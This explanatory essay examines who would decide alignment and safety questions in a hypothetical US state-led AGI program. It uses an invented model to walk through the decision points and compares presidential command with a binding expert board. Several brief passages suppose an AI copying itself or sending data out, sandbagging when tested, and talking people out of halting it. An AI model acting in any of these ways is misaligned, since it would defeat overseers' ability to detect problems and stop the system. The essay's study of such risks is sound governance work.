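# Who Would Decide on Alignment and Safety in a State-Led AGI Program

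## What a state-led AGI program would be, and which decisions are at stake

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do the whole range of human intellectual work, though there is no agreed threshold. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member body that advises American lawmakers, defines AGI as at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" and also better than the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine that only matched a competent professional at everything would meet the first condition but not the second. The second condition is closer to what many writers call superintelligence, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities.

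Alignment is the problem of getting an AGI system to pursue the goals its developers intend and to stay within the limits they set. Part of the problem is technical, since what a model learns in training can differ from what its developers wanted it to learn. Someone also has to choose the goals and limits, and engineering cannot determine who that should be. An alignment decision is any choice about what developers train a system to value and obey, what evidence of safety is enough, or whether to train, use, release or halt it.

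A state-led AGI program is an effort to build AGI in which a government, not a company, has the final say over major decisions, whoever owns the buildings, chips and software. Barnett and Scher, who work at a Berkeley nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, describe a narrower "US National Project", in which the US government races to build advanced AI and to gain unilateral control over AI development worldwide. A state-led program could exist without that ambition, and a government could in principle take charge in order to develop AGI more slowly.

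### Degrees of state control

The lightest form of control is a duty to report, under which a company builds what it likes but must tell the government about it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI worked roughly this way. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

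Release reviews go further, because officials examine a model before the public gets it. Their effect depends on what officials can do if they object to a model, and under Trump's order of June 2, 2026 they can do little. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, stressed that Trump was asking, not requiring, companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day review. The government's main civilian testers work at CAISSI, a Commerce Department center that began as the AI Safety Institute and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before it was renamed in 2026. Some people want the center's role to stay modest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) partly defends voluntary testing against proposals for an "FDA for AI models", an agency whose refusal would keep a model off the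 market.

When an AI company does classified work under contract, the state becomes a demanding customer. The company keeps its model but installs versions on secure government networks, and its staff need security clearances. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked in classified settings on these terms but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, by then calling itself the Department of War, fought the company over those limits. Such a contract gives the government leverage over how it may use a model, but much less over what the company trains next.

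In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the state owns the site and the equipment, and a company or university hires the staff and runs the laboratory under contract. The US nuclear weapons laboratories work this way. The University of California managed Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, for more than sixty years. In an AGI version, the government might own the data center and the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), while former staff of an AI company do the research.

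Under full ownership, the most extreme form of state control, the state buys or seizes a company, or builds its own, and the researchers work for a public employer. The Cairo Review essay calls this unlikely in the United States short of a crisis, partly because a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly. It predicts that the government will first seek visibility into the labs' work, then set conditions on training and release, then integrate the labs with defense and intelligence work, and nationalize them outright only if all of these steps fall short. By its account, soft nationalization, meaning growing state control through contracts, export controls, reviews or equity stakes without a takeover, is already under way. That seems right about the direction, but the term is very broad if it includes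 a review that a company may decline.

Different parties can hold ownership and control at any of these points. China's government has a great deal of control over AI companies it does not own. According to The Cairo Review, its tools include cybersecurity reviews, model registration, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance through party channels, and having them gives Beijing less reason to seize anything. A "golden share", which carries control rights out of proportion to its value, has a similar effect on a smaller scale. The US government holds one in US Steel.

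In the opposite case, a state owns a lot but decides little. Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* makes this criticism of a plan by the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz to make large AI firms pay a tax in stock, which would give the public shares with limited governance rights. Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar, thinks the main purpose of such a tax is to regulate, so he wants to add a golden share. The same gap can be less obvious at a contractor-operated laboratory, where the government may own every machine but still depend on the contractor's scientists to learn what the machines are doing.

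### Six decisions and one invented model

"The final say over major decisions" covers at least six separate decisions: what goes into the model specification, how much risk is acceptable, whether a training run may start, whether the model may be used inside the organization that built it, whether it may be released to anyone outside, and who can stop it in an emergency.

Suppose that an American program of the near future, housed in a government-owned laboratory with a contractor running it, sets out to build a model called Juniper. (Juniper is invented, and so is every arrangement described here for it.)

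Before training begins, someone has to write Juniper's model specification, which states how it should behave and whose instructions take priority. Companies write these documents for their own models today, but a White House official approves Juniper's, which ranks orders from the military chain of command above the contractor's usage rules. The drafters also have to decide whether Juniper should refuse an unlawful order and, if so, whose interpretation of the law it should follow.

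A separate safety board sets the acceptable level of risk. It decides that Juniper may proceed only if the chance of losing control of it is below one in a thousand. No one knows how to measure such a chance that precisely, so in practice the board's power is to decide what evidence is good enough. It asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use matters because a safety case for answering scientists' questions does very little to show that the system can safely run a power grid.

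The Secretary of Energy approves the training run because the Energy Department controls the computing cluster and the electricity. The Secretary has to work within a budget and has promised the president a result by a certain month.

Once Juniper is finished, the laboratory's director, who works for the contractor, puts ten thousand copies of it to work writing code and designing its successor. This is internal deployment, with no customers and no announcement, so the public would have no occasion to object. It may still be the most consequential of the six decisions, because a system that speeds up AI research changes how soon every later decision must be made.

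Current proposals for oversight often omit this stage. For example, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban deploying a model without taking part in federal testing. The ban covers only access "outside the custody of the developer", so it would not apply to the ten thousand copies of Juniper. The bill might not cover the program at all, since it applies to developers who build for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and a government laboratory building for its own use arguably does not.

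The Commerce Department decides on outside release, relying on CAISSI's tests. For a state program, "outside" could mean another agency, an allied government, a favored contractor or the general public. A model could go to any of the first three without ever being released to the public, so rules that cover only public release might never apply to it.

The power to stop a system and the power to keep it stopped can belong to different people. In an emergency, whoever is on shift decides whether to halt the system. An engineer working at night might see copies of Juniper sending data to an address nobody recognizes, and shut down the cluster. Most people would want the engineer to have that power. It is harder to settle who should decide when to restart Juniper. If it has by then become part of the military's cyber defenses, the Secretary of War will want it back within the hour, while the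 board will want to know what happened.

The six decisions therefore have six owners, and none of them is in charge of alignment as a whole. Their powers also depend on one another. The board's one-in-a-thousand rule has no effect on the ten thousand copies unless the laboratory director must consult the board before using Juniper internally. And if the president has removal power over the board's members, meaning the power to dismiss them, a refusal by the board may last only until the president replaces them with people who will approve.

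Two other arrangements could change the outcome even if all six owners stayed the same. An independent technical authority is an engineering office that owns the safety requirements, can refuse exceptions to them, and does not report to the manager responsible for schedule and cost. A dissent channel is a formal process that would let the night engineer, for example, contest the restart above the supervisor level.

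### From a forecast to a share offer

The idea of an American government AGI program moved from a forecast to official proposals within a few months of 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that year that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028, mainly because the national security state would not leave superintelligence to startups. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between cloud providers, AI labs and the government, rather than literal nationalization. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Such a program would be fully state-led, though the companies might keep their names.

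In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations, the top one being that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. To carry this out, the commission proposed that the executive branch get broad multiyear contracting authority to pay AI, cloud and data center companies, and that the Secretary of Defense give the AI supply chain a "DX" priority rating. These steps concern money and speed, not who would judge whether the resulting system is safe.

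The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, introduced in the Senate on September 29, 2025, would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would also develop options for overseeing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", but the bill would not itself nationalize anything. As introduced, it also would not give the Energy Department a veto over release, so a developer that took part in the testing could still release a model that did badly.

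Senator Marsha Blackburn included a similar evaluation program in a much larger discussion draft in March 2026 (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation attacked it partly on security grounds. It argued that handing model weights to the Energy Department would give spies another target, and that the department has a poor security record, with 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014 and a breach in July 2025 of the plant that makes roughly 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. Any proposal for the state to hold an AGI's weights would have to answer the same objection.

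Between the two Senate texts, on November 24, 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. It is a program to speed up scientific research with AI, not the program the commission had asked for, though the order describes it as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, as Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* notes. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has general leadership and Energy Secretary Chris Wright carries it out, Tech Policy Press reported. The work includes training AI models, but these are "scientific foundation models" and agents for testing hypotheses and automating research, according to the order's text in the Federal Register (2025). The Department of Energy (2025) says the program aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering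 within a decade.

By October 2026 the department was describing the work more grandly, as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science," and counted 297 projects in the first year's cohort (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) put that month's second-phase awards at $159 million, about 1 percent of the $14 billion that OpenAI projected it would lose in 2026, as Lichtenberg reported. In November, Darío Gil, who runs the mission, was still rebutting reports that his office had diverted research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Genesis is a large state program that uses AI for science, but it does not give the government the final say over anyone's attempt to build AGI.

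In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list that Congress supplies, and the Senate would confirm them. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* states that the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The commission would also name directors to the companies' boards, the American Action Forum noted. With half the votes and seats on each board, it could plausibly influence all six of Juniper's decisions. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned in response that nationalizing AI could leave the United States with a "CCP-style social credit system", as Lichtenberg reported. Roll Call (2026) judged the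 bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

Trump's version sounds similar but is quite different. On June 5 he told reporters that the American public could become "a partner with the companies". According to reporting summarized in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026), the talks behind the remark were about companies voluntarily handing over shares whose returns might pay for dividends to households. This plan would share money but leaves open who would vote the shares. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for such a stake existed at the time, although the administration already held stakes in Intel and IBM. By July, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam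 Altman, was reportedly floating 5 percent from each leading company, though a holding of that size with ordinary voting rights would not be enough to decide anything by itself.

As of December 2026, the United States has no publicly known state-led AGI program. Private companies own the leading American models and make most of the six decisions about them. The federal government has a voluntary review before release, a testing center, defense and intelligence contracts, a science program that has been compared to the Manhattan Project, and export controls and other powers that it has used at least once to restrict a model already on the market. The two Senate texts that mention nationalization are not law, nor is the Sanders bill, and there is no publicly known federal stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. Evidence about how a full program would make its decisions must therefore come from older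 state programs in other fields or from the partial control the government already has.

Views on who should hold authority in such a program fall into roughly four camps. The first would give it to the president, acting through the chain of command that already controls nuclear weapons. The second wants an expert board whose veto binds everyone in the program, including the officials who fund it. The third would leave decisions with the developers, who know the systems best, and have outside auditors, regulators and courts check their work. The fourth would require several separate powers to agree before the program takes its most dangerous steps.

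## The case for the president and the chain of command

The president's orders to the armed forces pass down a chain of command, the line of officials and officers who must carry them out. In "The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes the fullest argument for putting AGI under the same authority. He forecasts a government project, but he also gives reasons why the government should be in charge under any administration, and those reasons don't depend on the forecast coming true.

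### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. If so, a company that built it first would hold more military power than the state. He compares leaving superintelligence to a startup with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He admires the AI labs' commercial achievements and writes that he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in technology. But he objects that the labs are still startups, and that competition could push each of them to skip precautions because the others might.

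This argument depends on treating superintelligence as a weapon first and a product second. The Cairo Review reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison to a weapon because the same chips serve video games, logistics and medical imaging. Aschenbrenner answers that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which private companies developed after the government had built the weapons, and he expects AGI to follow the same order.

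His next reason is that a model's weights can be stolen, and anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner doubts that the labs are on course to keep their weights from North Korea, and thinks no private company could hold out alone against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. The state could vet researchers, monitor them, limit their freedom to leave and put guards around the data centers. He thinks security is nearly enough by itself to justify a government project, partly because a lab's safety precautions stop mattering once someone else has the weights and can run the model without those precautions.

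I'd be a mistake to read too much into this step, however.

This kind of security requires the state's help, but that doesn't determine who should write the model specification or decide how much risk is acceptable. Intelligence agencies could guard a private lab's weights and leave both decisions to the lab. The government's security record is also mixed, as the Energy Department's past breaches suggest.

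The case rests mainly on the chain of command itself. Aschenbrenner calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted old institutions over newly designed ones. He writes that the American military could already kill almost every civilian in the country, and that centuries-old courts, laws and habits, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders, prevent it from doing so. He says the labs' special governance structures failed their first test, presumably meaning November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman and had to take him back within days. Nobody tries to check the government's nuclear power by giving companies their own nuclear weapons.

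Nuclear command offers some evidence for this. According to the Congressional Research Service, only the president can order a launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. That is an alarming amount of power for one person, yet no president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of how presidents handled this authority, found that most were horrified by the plans for total nuclear war and tried to avoid nuclear use even when they made threats. But it also found that presidents did not always follow advice and that mishaps undermined the command system. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* also cites Richard Nixon's heavy drinking and John F. Kennedy's strong pain medication as reasons for worry.

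It is hard to tell how much of the good outcome came from the chain of command and how much from fear or luck. Fear may not carry over to AGI. A president considering a nuclear strike knows roughly how terrible it would be, but one considering deploying an AGI would see large benefits and a danger that experts dispute.

In Aschenbrenner's account, scientists first have to convince the government that the technology is real. This took years with the atomic bomb, and Enrico Fermi waited months for officials to give him about $6,000 for his early research. Once the program starts, scientists build the system and measure its behavior at a secure site, much as Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory worked under General Leslie Groves. Aschenbrenner gives them no vote on whether to train or use it. He wants the Senate to confirm key officials, since the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress and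 even the vice president. But he concedes that hardly anyone has worked out what a sane chain of command would look like, and he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

### Who can be voted out

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Altman called for a debate on whether elected governments or unelected companies should have more power over advanced AI, as Open Forum's *Gods and demons* recounts. One can favor the government without believing that superintelligence is a weapon. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, pointed out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is unelected and does not answer to the public. The Department of War, by contrast, answers to a president who does. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, emphasized the power to remove decision-makers. In a passage that Thompson quotes,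 he defends the people's right "to elect and unelect the authorities making these decisions". A company's good principles don't give the public that protection, because Anthropic could change its mind tomorrow, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) observed.

Luckey also argued that a supplier makes military policy if it decides how to interpret a contract's limits on weapons. If a contract bans autonomous weapons except in defense, for example, someone must decide what counts as autonomous and whether protecting a ship during an offensive counts as defense. A model specification would raise the same problem, because its drafters cannot foresee every case and someone would have to interpret it.

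Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, replied in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026) that Luckey had conflated two claims. Wiblin argued that democracy lets elected leaders decide on national security but does not oblige anyone to supply products for whatever purpose the government chooses. He also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. His distinction is a strong argument against coercing a supplier. It is a weaker argument against a program in which the government builds its own model with willing staff, though it would matter again if the labs joined a nominally voluntary merger under threat.

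A bigger problem is that the argument for elected government doesn't justify giving the decision to the president alone. Thompson wanted Congress and the president to decide. The technology writer John Gruber, who shared his dislike of corporate rule, complained that Congress was absent from the affair (Gruber, 2026). Elections are also slow to correct a bad decision. Aschenbrenner expects the hardest choices to fall within about a year, and a second-term president will not face the voters again. Voters can punish a bad decision only if they hear about it, and a classified program makes that less likely.

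### Speed in a crisis

Alexander Hamilton defended a single executive in *Federalist 70* in 1788 partly because one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than a group. Nuclear launch is the extreme modern case. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles in half that time, so by some estimates the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying that the system is "not designed to debate the decision".

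Aschenbrenner expects AGI to bring a similar emergency, with the situation changing every week, and he thinks ordinary regulation would be far too slow. He gives the example of deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months when alignment measurements look ambiguous and intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. That choice would be very hard, but it is less urgent than responding to a missile attack, and a small group could make it in a few days. Other emergencies would leave only minutes, for example if a model were copying itself to outside servers. The president would then be too slow as well, and the engineer on shift would have to act.

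The debate over nuclear weapons divides in much the same way. Nearly everyone agrees that a president under attack has no time to consult Congress, but they disagree about striking first, which several bills introduced in 2025 would restrict. Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn of the Nuclear Threat Initiative criticize procedures that favor "speed over consultation and deliberation", and other critics point to false warnings during the Cold War that could have started a war if a president had acted on them. Defenders of the procedures answer that a president can always wait. In an AGI program, the need for speed is a good reason to let someone halt a system immediately, but a much weaker reason to let one person start or expand one without consulting anybody.

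### Juniper under presidential command

Under this view, the president would have authority over all six of Juniper's decisions, instead of each having an independent owner. The president would delegate most of them but could take any of them back.

The White House would approve the model specification, and the executive branch's own lawyers would say which orders are lawful. This creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because he counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the safeguards. The Congressional Research Service says doubts about the legality of a nuclear order would more likely lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal. Even that requires officers who raise doubts. If copies of Juniper took over the officers' work and obeyed every order, one protection against a coup would be gone. Someone who trusts the chain of command because of its checks should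 therefore want the specification to require Juniper to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and want it to be hard for a president to delete that clause.

The safety board's one-in-a-thousand risk limit would become advisory. The Energy Secretary would still approve training runs, but if the board objected, the president would decide and could accept a higher risk.

Presidential control would improve on current practice most in decisions about internal deployment. The laboratory's director could not put ten thousand copies of Juniper to work on their own authority. Aschenbrenner notes that private companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled weapon. A rule for AGI could follow that precedent, although his own proposal gives companies a larger role.

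The government would keep military uses of AGI for itself and let companies develop civilian ones once the president judged that the initial danger had passed. Allies might get access earlier. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use atomic weapons against others without each other's consent. A modern version would give a foreign leader a say over an American president's decision.

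In an emergency the night engineer could still shut Juniper down under standing orders. The decision to restart it would go up the chain of command to the president, who could hear from the Secretary of War and the safety board first.

### Can a president judge a safety case?

Almost no president could read Juniper's safety case and find the flaw in it. Presidents who aren't physicists can decide on nuclear strategy, the usual comparison, because advisers explain the options and planners can predict fairly well what a warhead will do. With a safety case, the experts may disagree about whether the tests measure the right thing, and a president would be choosing which experts to believe.

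Defenders of presidential authority can argue that estimating the chance of losing control of AGI is a technical job, but deciding how much of that risk the country should run, and for what gain, is a political one. Machine learning experts have no special right to make that choice for everyone else. I find this persuasive up to a point, but the two jobs are hard to separate when the estimate is vague.

 

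If an honest estimate ranges from one in ten thousand to one in twenty, whoever picks the number for the briefing makes much of the decision.

The president who sets the acceptable risk would also take the blame if China built AGI first, so every report of Chinese progress would be a reason to accept weaker evidence of safety. Aschenbrenner would answer that somebody has to weigh the danger of an unsafe system against the danger of losing to China, and that a unified project could be more cautious than competing labs. It could "spend some of our lead" on safety work because no domestic competitor would overtake it during the delay. This is a real advantage if there is a lead and the president knows how large it is. The president would have to judge both from intelligence reports by agencies in the same chain of command.

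State control could also speed up the race. According to the Cairo Review, the biggest danger is that each government will read the other's growing control over its labs as proof of a military program. Chinese analysts already interpret the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic this way. A presidential AGI program would give them much stronger evidence, and Beijing's response would add to the pressure on the president.

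### How China steers its AI companies

In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy, describes the bodies through which Beijing controls AI companies it does not own. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads in writing and enforcing binding rules, and it set up the systems under which companies must register models and test them before deployment. It long focused on political content, but in the past two years or so it and its subordinate bodies have also begun to address AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, coordinates policy across ministries. The science ministry advises the leadership on where AI is heading, and the industry ministry handles industrial uses and standards.

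The Communist Party, which sits above these agencies, holds the real power. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, chairs the party commission over the Cyberspace Administration, and Ding Xuexiang, another member of the Politburo Standing Committee, chairs the one for science and technology. Sheehan finds that these higher bodies give political direction and approval but usually leave the details of regulation to the agencies. He warns that outsiders can see only part of the internal politics. For instance, the planning commission's coordinating role has never been public.

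Chinese companies do some of the checking themselves. The draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, from the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies, requires AI developers to set up or hire ethics committees. The committees must confirm that a technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the Party-led social order. China issued a final trial version in April 2026. An American safety board would presumably not have to protect the governing party, but a president with the power to remove its members might be tempted to ask them to do so.

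The state also brings private firms into its own projects. CGTN's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026) reports, for example, that in February 2026 state-owned enterprises, guided by the agency that supervises them, formed a consortium for robotics and other "embodied" AI that includes private companies and universities.

Export rules that Beijing proposed on October 16, 2026 show how it can claim authority over model releases without running a lab. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to keep AI "under human control", as Chan (2026) reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarizes details from an account affiliated with state television. The draft would ban exports of models trained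 on China's "core data" and restrict models that used more than 10^26 operations in training, have more than 2 trillion parameters or rank in the global top ten for capability. Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps and online services, and open-source releases would get automatic licenses. Two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had already registered and received permission. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the flow of models, though it was not doing so.

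Lawyers who took part in the consultations said the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. This is consistent with Cheng and Lim (2025), who argue in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* against the common view that Chinese AI governance is purely top-down.

Beijing presumably has the power to seize a lab, but the Cairo Review argues that it probably would not, because the labs depend on talented engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. A nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Beijing might reconsider if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, if a model caused a major safety or political incident, or if war threatened over Taiwan. Even then, the essay predicts that tighter licensing and direct instructions would come before any formal takeover.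 An American president might likewise gain final authority over alignment decisions without nationalizing a lab, but would need legal powers that Chinese leaders can take for granted.

The Chinese case does not support the argument from elections, since voters cannot remove Xi, but it offers some evidence on how leaders with concentrated power respond to a rival. In 2023, officials drafted a rule that all training data must comply with information controls and reflect "core socialist values", which would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). The final version, that July, applied only to output that the general public could see. Sheehan describes a broader shift in the same period, when the gap with the United States after ChatGPT's release led the leadership to reconsider how far to put control ahead of development. These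 rules concerned political speech rather than losing control of a model, but the Party cares a great deal about political speech and still loosened them when it feared falling behind.

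## The case for an expert safety board with binding power

A president who cannot judge a safety case and will be blamed if China builds AGI first might accept weak evidence. Supporters of an expert board would give the decision to people who understand the evidence and haven't promised anyone a finished model. If the board voted no, the program would have to wait, even if its managers or the White House wanted to proceed.

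*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed version of this idea. Hastings-Woodhouse based it on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and borrowed heavily from nuclear regulation and practices in other dangerous industries. She assumes that the US government has already put AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and asks how to make that project less dangerous. She doesn't argue that the government should centralize development. Her conclusions are informed opinion about a kind of institution that nobody has yet run.

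Her plan covers loss of control over AI systems and catastrophic misuse of them. It mostly leaves out the danger that the people in charge of the project will abuse the power it gives them, which she calls a serious problem beyond her scope. She addresses that danger only briefly, when she asks planners to prepare for an attempted coup by a group inside the project.

### Members, appointment and powers

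The board would be civilian-led and made up of technical experts able to find the flaws in a safety case. They would have full votes, unlike the four physicists who advised the Interim Committee on the atomic bomb in 1945. Hastings-Woodhouse's model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints its members, and the Senate confirms them. It has up to five members, no more than three of them from the same party. The law requires members to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people for the president to consult.

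That board can demand a response from the Energy Department but cannot make the department obey. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closer precedent for binding power, since its five commissioners set rules that civilian reactor operators must follow.

An act of Congress would give the AGI board its authority. Its main powers would be to decide whether the project could train a large model at a new level of computing power, and whether it could use a model internally for particular kinds of research. The board would also set the acceptable level of risk, decide what the technical teams must report, and approve any plan for using AI to speed up AI research. Members would get the same access to data centers, information and staff as the contractors who work there.

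In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to be able to veto AI companies' models. A board inside a state program would have to bind the government itself, which is harder, especially if the president can remove its members.

With such a board, the Energy Secretary could no longer start Juniper's training run alone, and the laboratory's director would need the board's approval before putting ten thousand copies to work. But the board's listed powers don't cover the model specification, so a White House official could still decide whose orders Juniper obeys first. Release to outsiders isn't a separate checkpoint either, though it could arguably count as giving the model new permissions.

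### Four checkpoints and a safety case

The project would first have to stop for a board vote after finalizing the plans for Juniper's training run and before starting pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The board would vote again before post-training, when developers shape the model's behavior and add safety features, and again before anyone in the project used Juniper for research or other work. After that, it would vote each time the project wanted to give Juniper more access to systems, data or computing power, for example by connecting it to the internet.

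The board could approve a system for some uses only. It might let Juniper look for security holes in the laboratory's own software but forbid it to help design Juniper's successor.

These checkpoints come early because a model can do damage long before release. Spies could steal it, its own developers could misuse it, or it could copy itself out of the data center during training. Hastings-Woodhouse also worries that a model might recognize when it is being tested and underperform on purpose, so a single test at the end would not be enough.

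At each checkpoint the technical team would present a safety case and bear the burden of proof. If the evidence were inconclusive, the board would withhold approval. Nuclear regulators use a similar standard, requiring a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The safety case would also have to include an emergency plan for dangers that appeared after internal deployment.

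The board would need a supermajority to pass a checkpoint or restart training after a pause. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new test. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the board's size or how large the supermajority should be.

Technical teams would also report to the board between checkpoints, both at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. They would also report each time "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as well as extra hardware, grew by a set factor. When she was writing, OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the threshold for halting work, to give the board some warning.

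### The emergency halt

The night engineer who sees Juniper sending data to a strange address could not wait for a vote, so this plan would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run immediately. The engineer would call a designated contact, a more senior colleague on rotating duty, who would carry out the halt. That colleague would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it.

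Keeping the run stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people. The engineer might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams within an hour. If the threat looked credible, the case would go to the board and a senior executive branch official within several more hours. Unless someone resolved the problem at a lower level, the board would decide whether to resume.

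The president could also order an immediate halt, for instance if a foreign government threatened war over the project. The president would have to call the same contact, because Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data center cut off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote switch. But the president could not restart the run without the board. This arrangement fits the argument from speed better than full presidential command does.

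There are good precedents for letting junior people stop work. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that halts it, and after a series of fatal crashes in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew to challenge their captains. But halting an AGI program could cost far more than stopping a car production line, and a saboteur could exploit the same power. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version, in which staff request a halt and a compliance team quickly decides. She thinks letting staff halt a run themselves is the more cautious choice, because nobody can rule out losing control of a system within hours and because a saboteur could not keep the run stopped for long without senior approval.

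She wrote the procedure mainly for training runs. If Juniper were already defending military networks, shutting it down could expose them to attack, so the board would need to have approved a backup before letting the military depend on the model.

### Estimating the risk and deciding whether to take it

A team dedicated solely to monitoring risk would estimate the probability of each serious outcome at every checkpoint and forecast the risk several steps ahead. The board, the project's leaders and the safety teams would decide how to respond, including whether to train or use the model.

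The reasoning comes from a 1983 National Research Council report, mainly about hazardous chemicals. Estimating a risk is supposed to be descriptive, but managing it requires value judgments about which risks are worth taking for which gains. When the same people do both, the decision they want to make can distort their estimate. For example, a manager who has promised the president a finished Juniper by March has a reason to find that the risk is small.

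The council wanted a clear conceptual distinction between the two jobs but didn't recommend fully separate staffs, because it feared they would stop communicating. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes and the geopolitical pressure justify a separate team for AGI, and suggests weekly meetings to share information.

This would help with one weakness of presidential control, because the person who picks the risk number for the president's briefing would have no deadline to meet. But separation would not make the number accurate, and she concedes that there is no established method for forecasting AI catastrophes. She suggests that the team could use the project's own models as forecasters if the board agreed, which might mean using Juniper to forecast its own risk.

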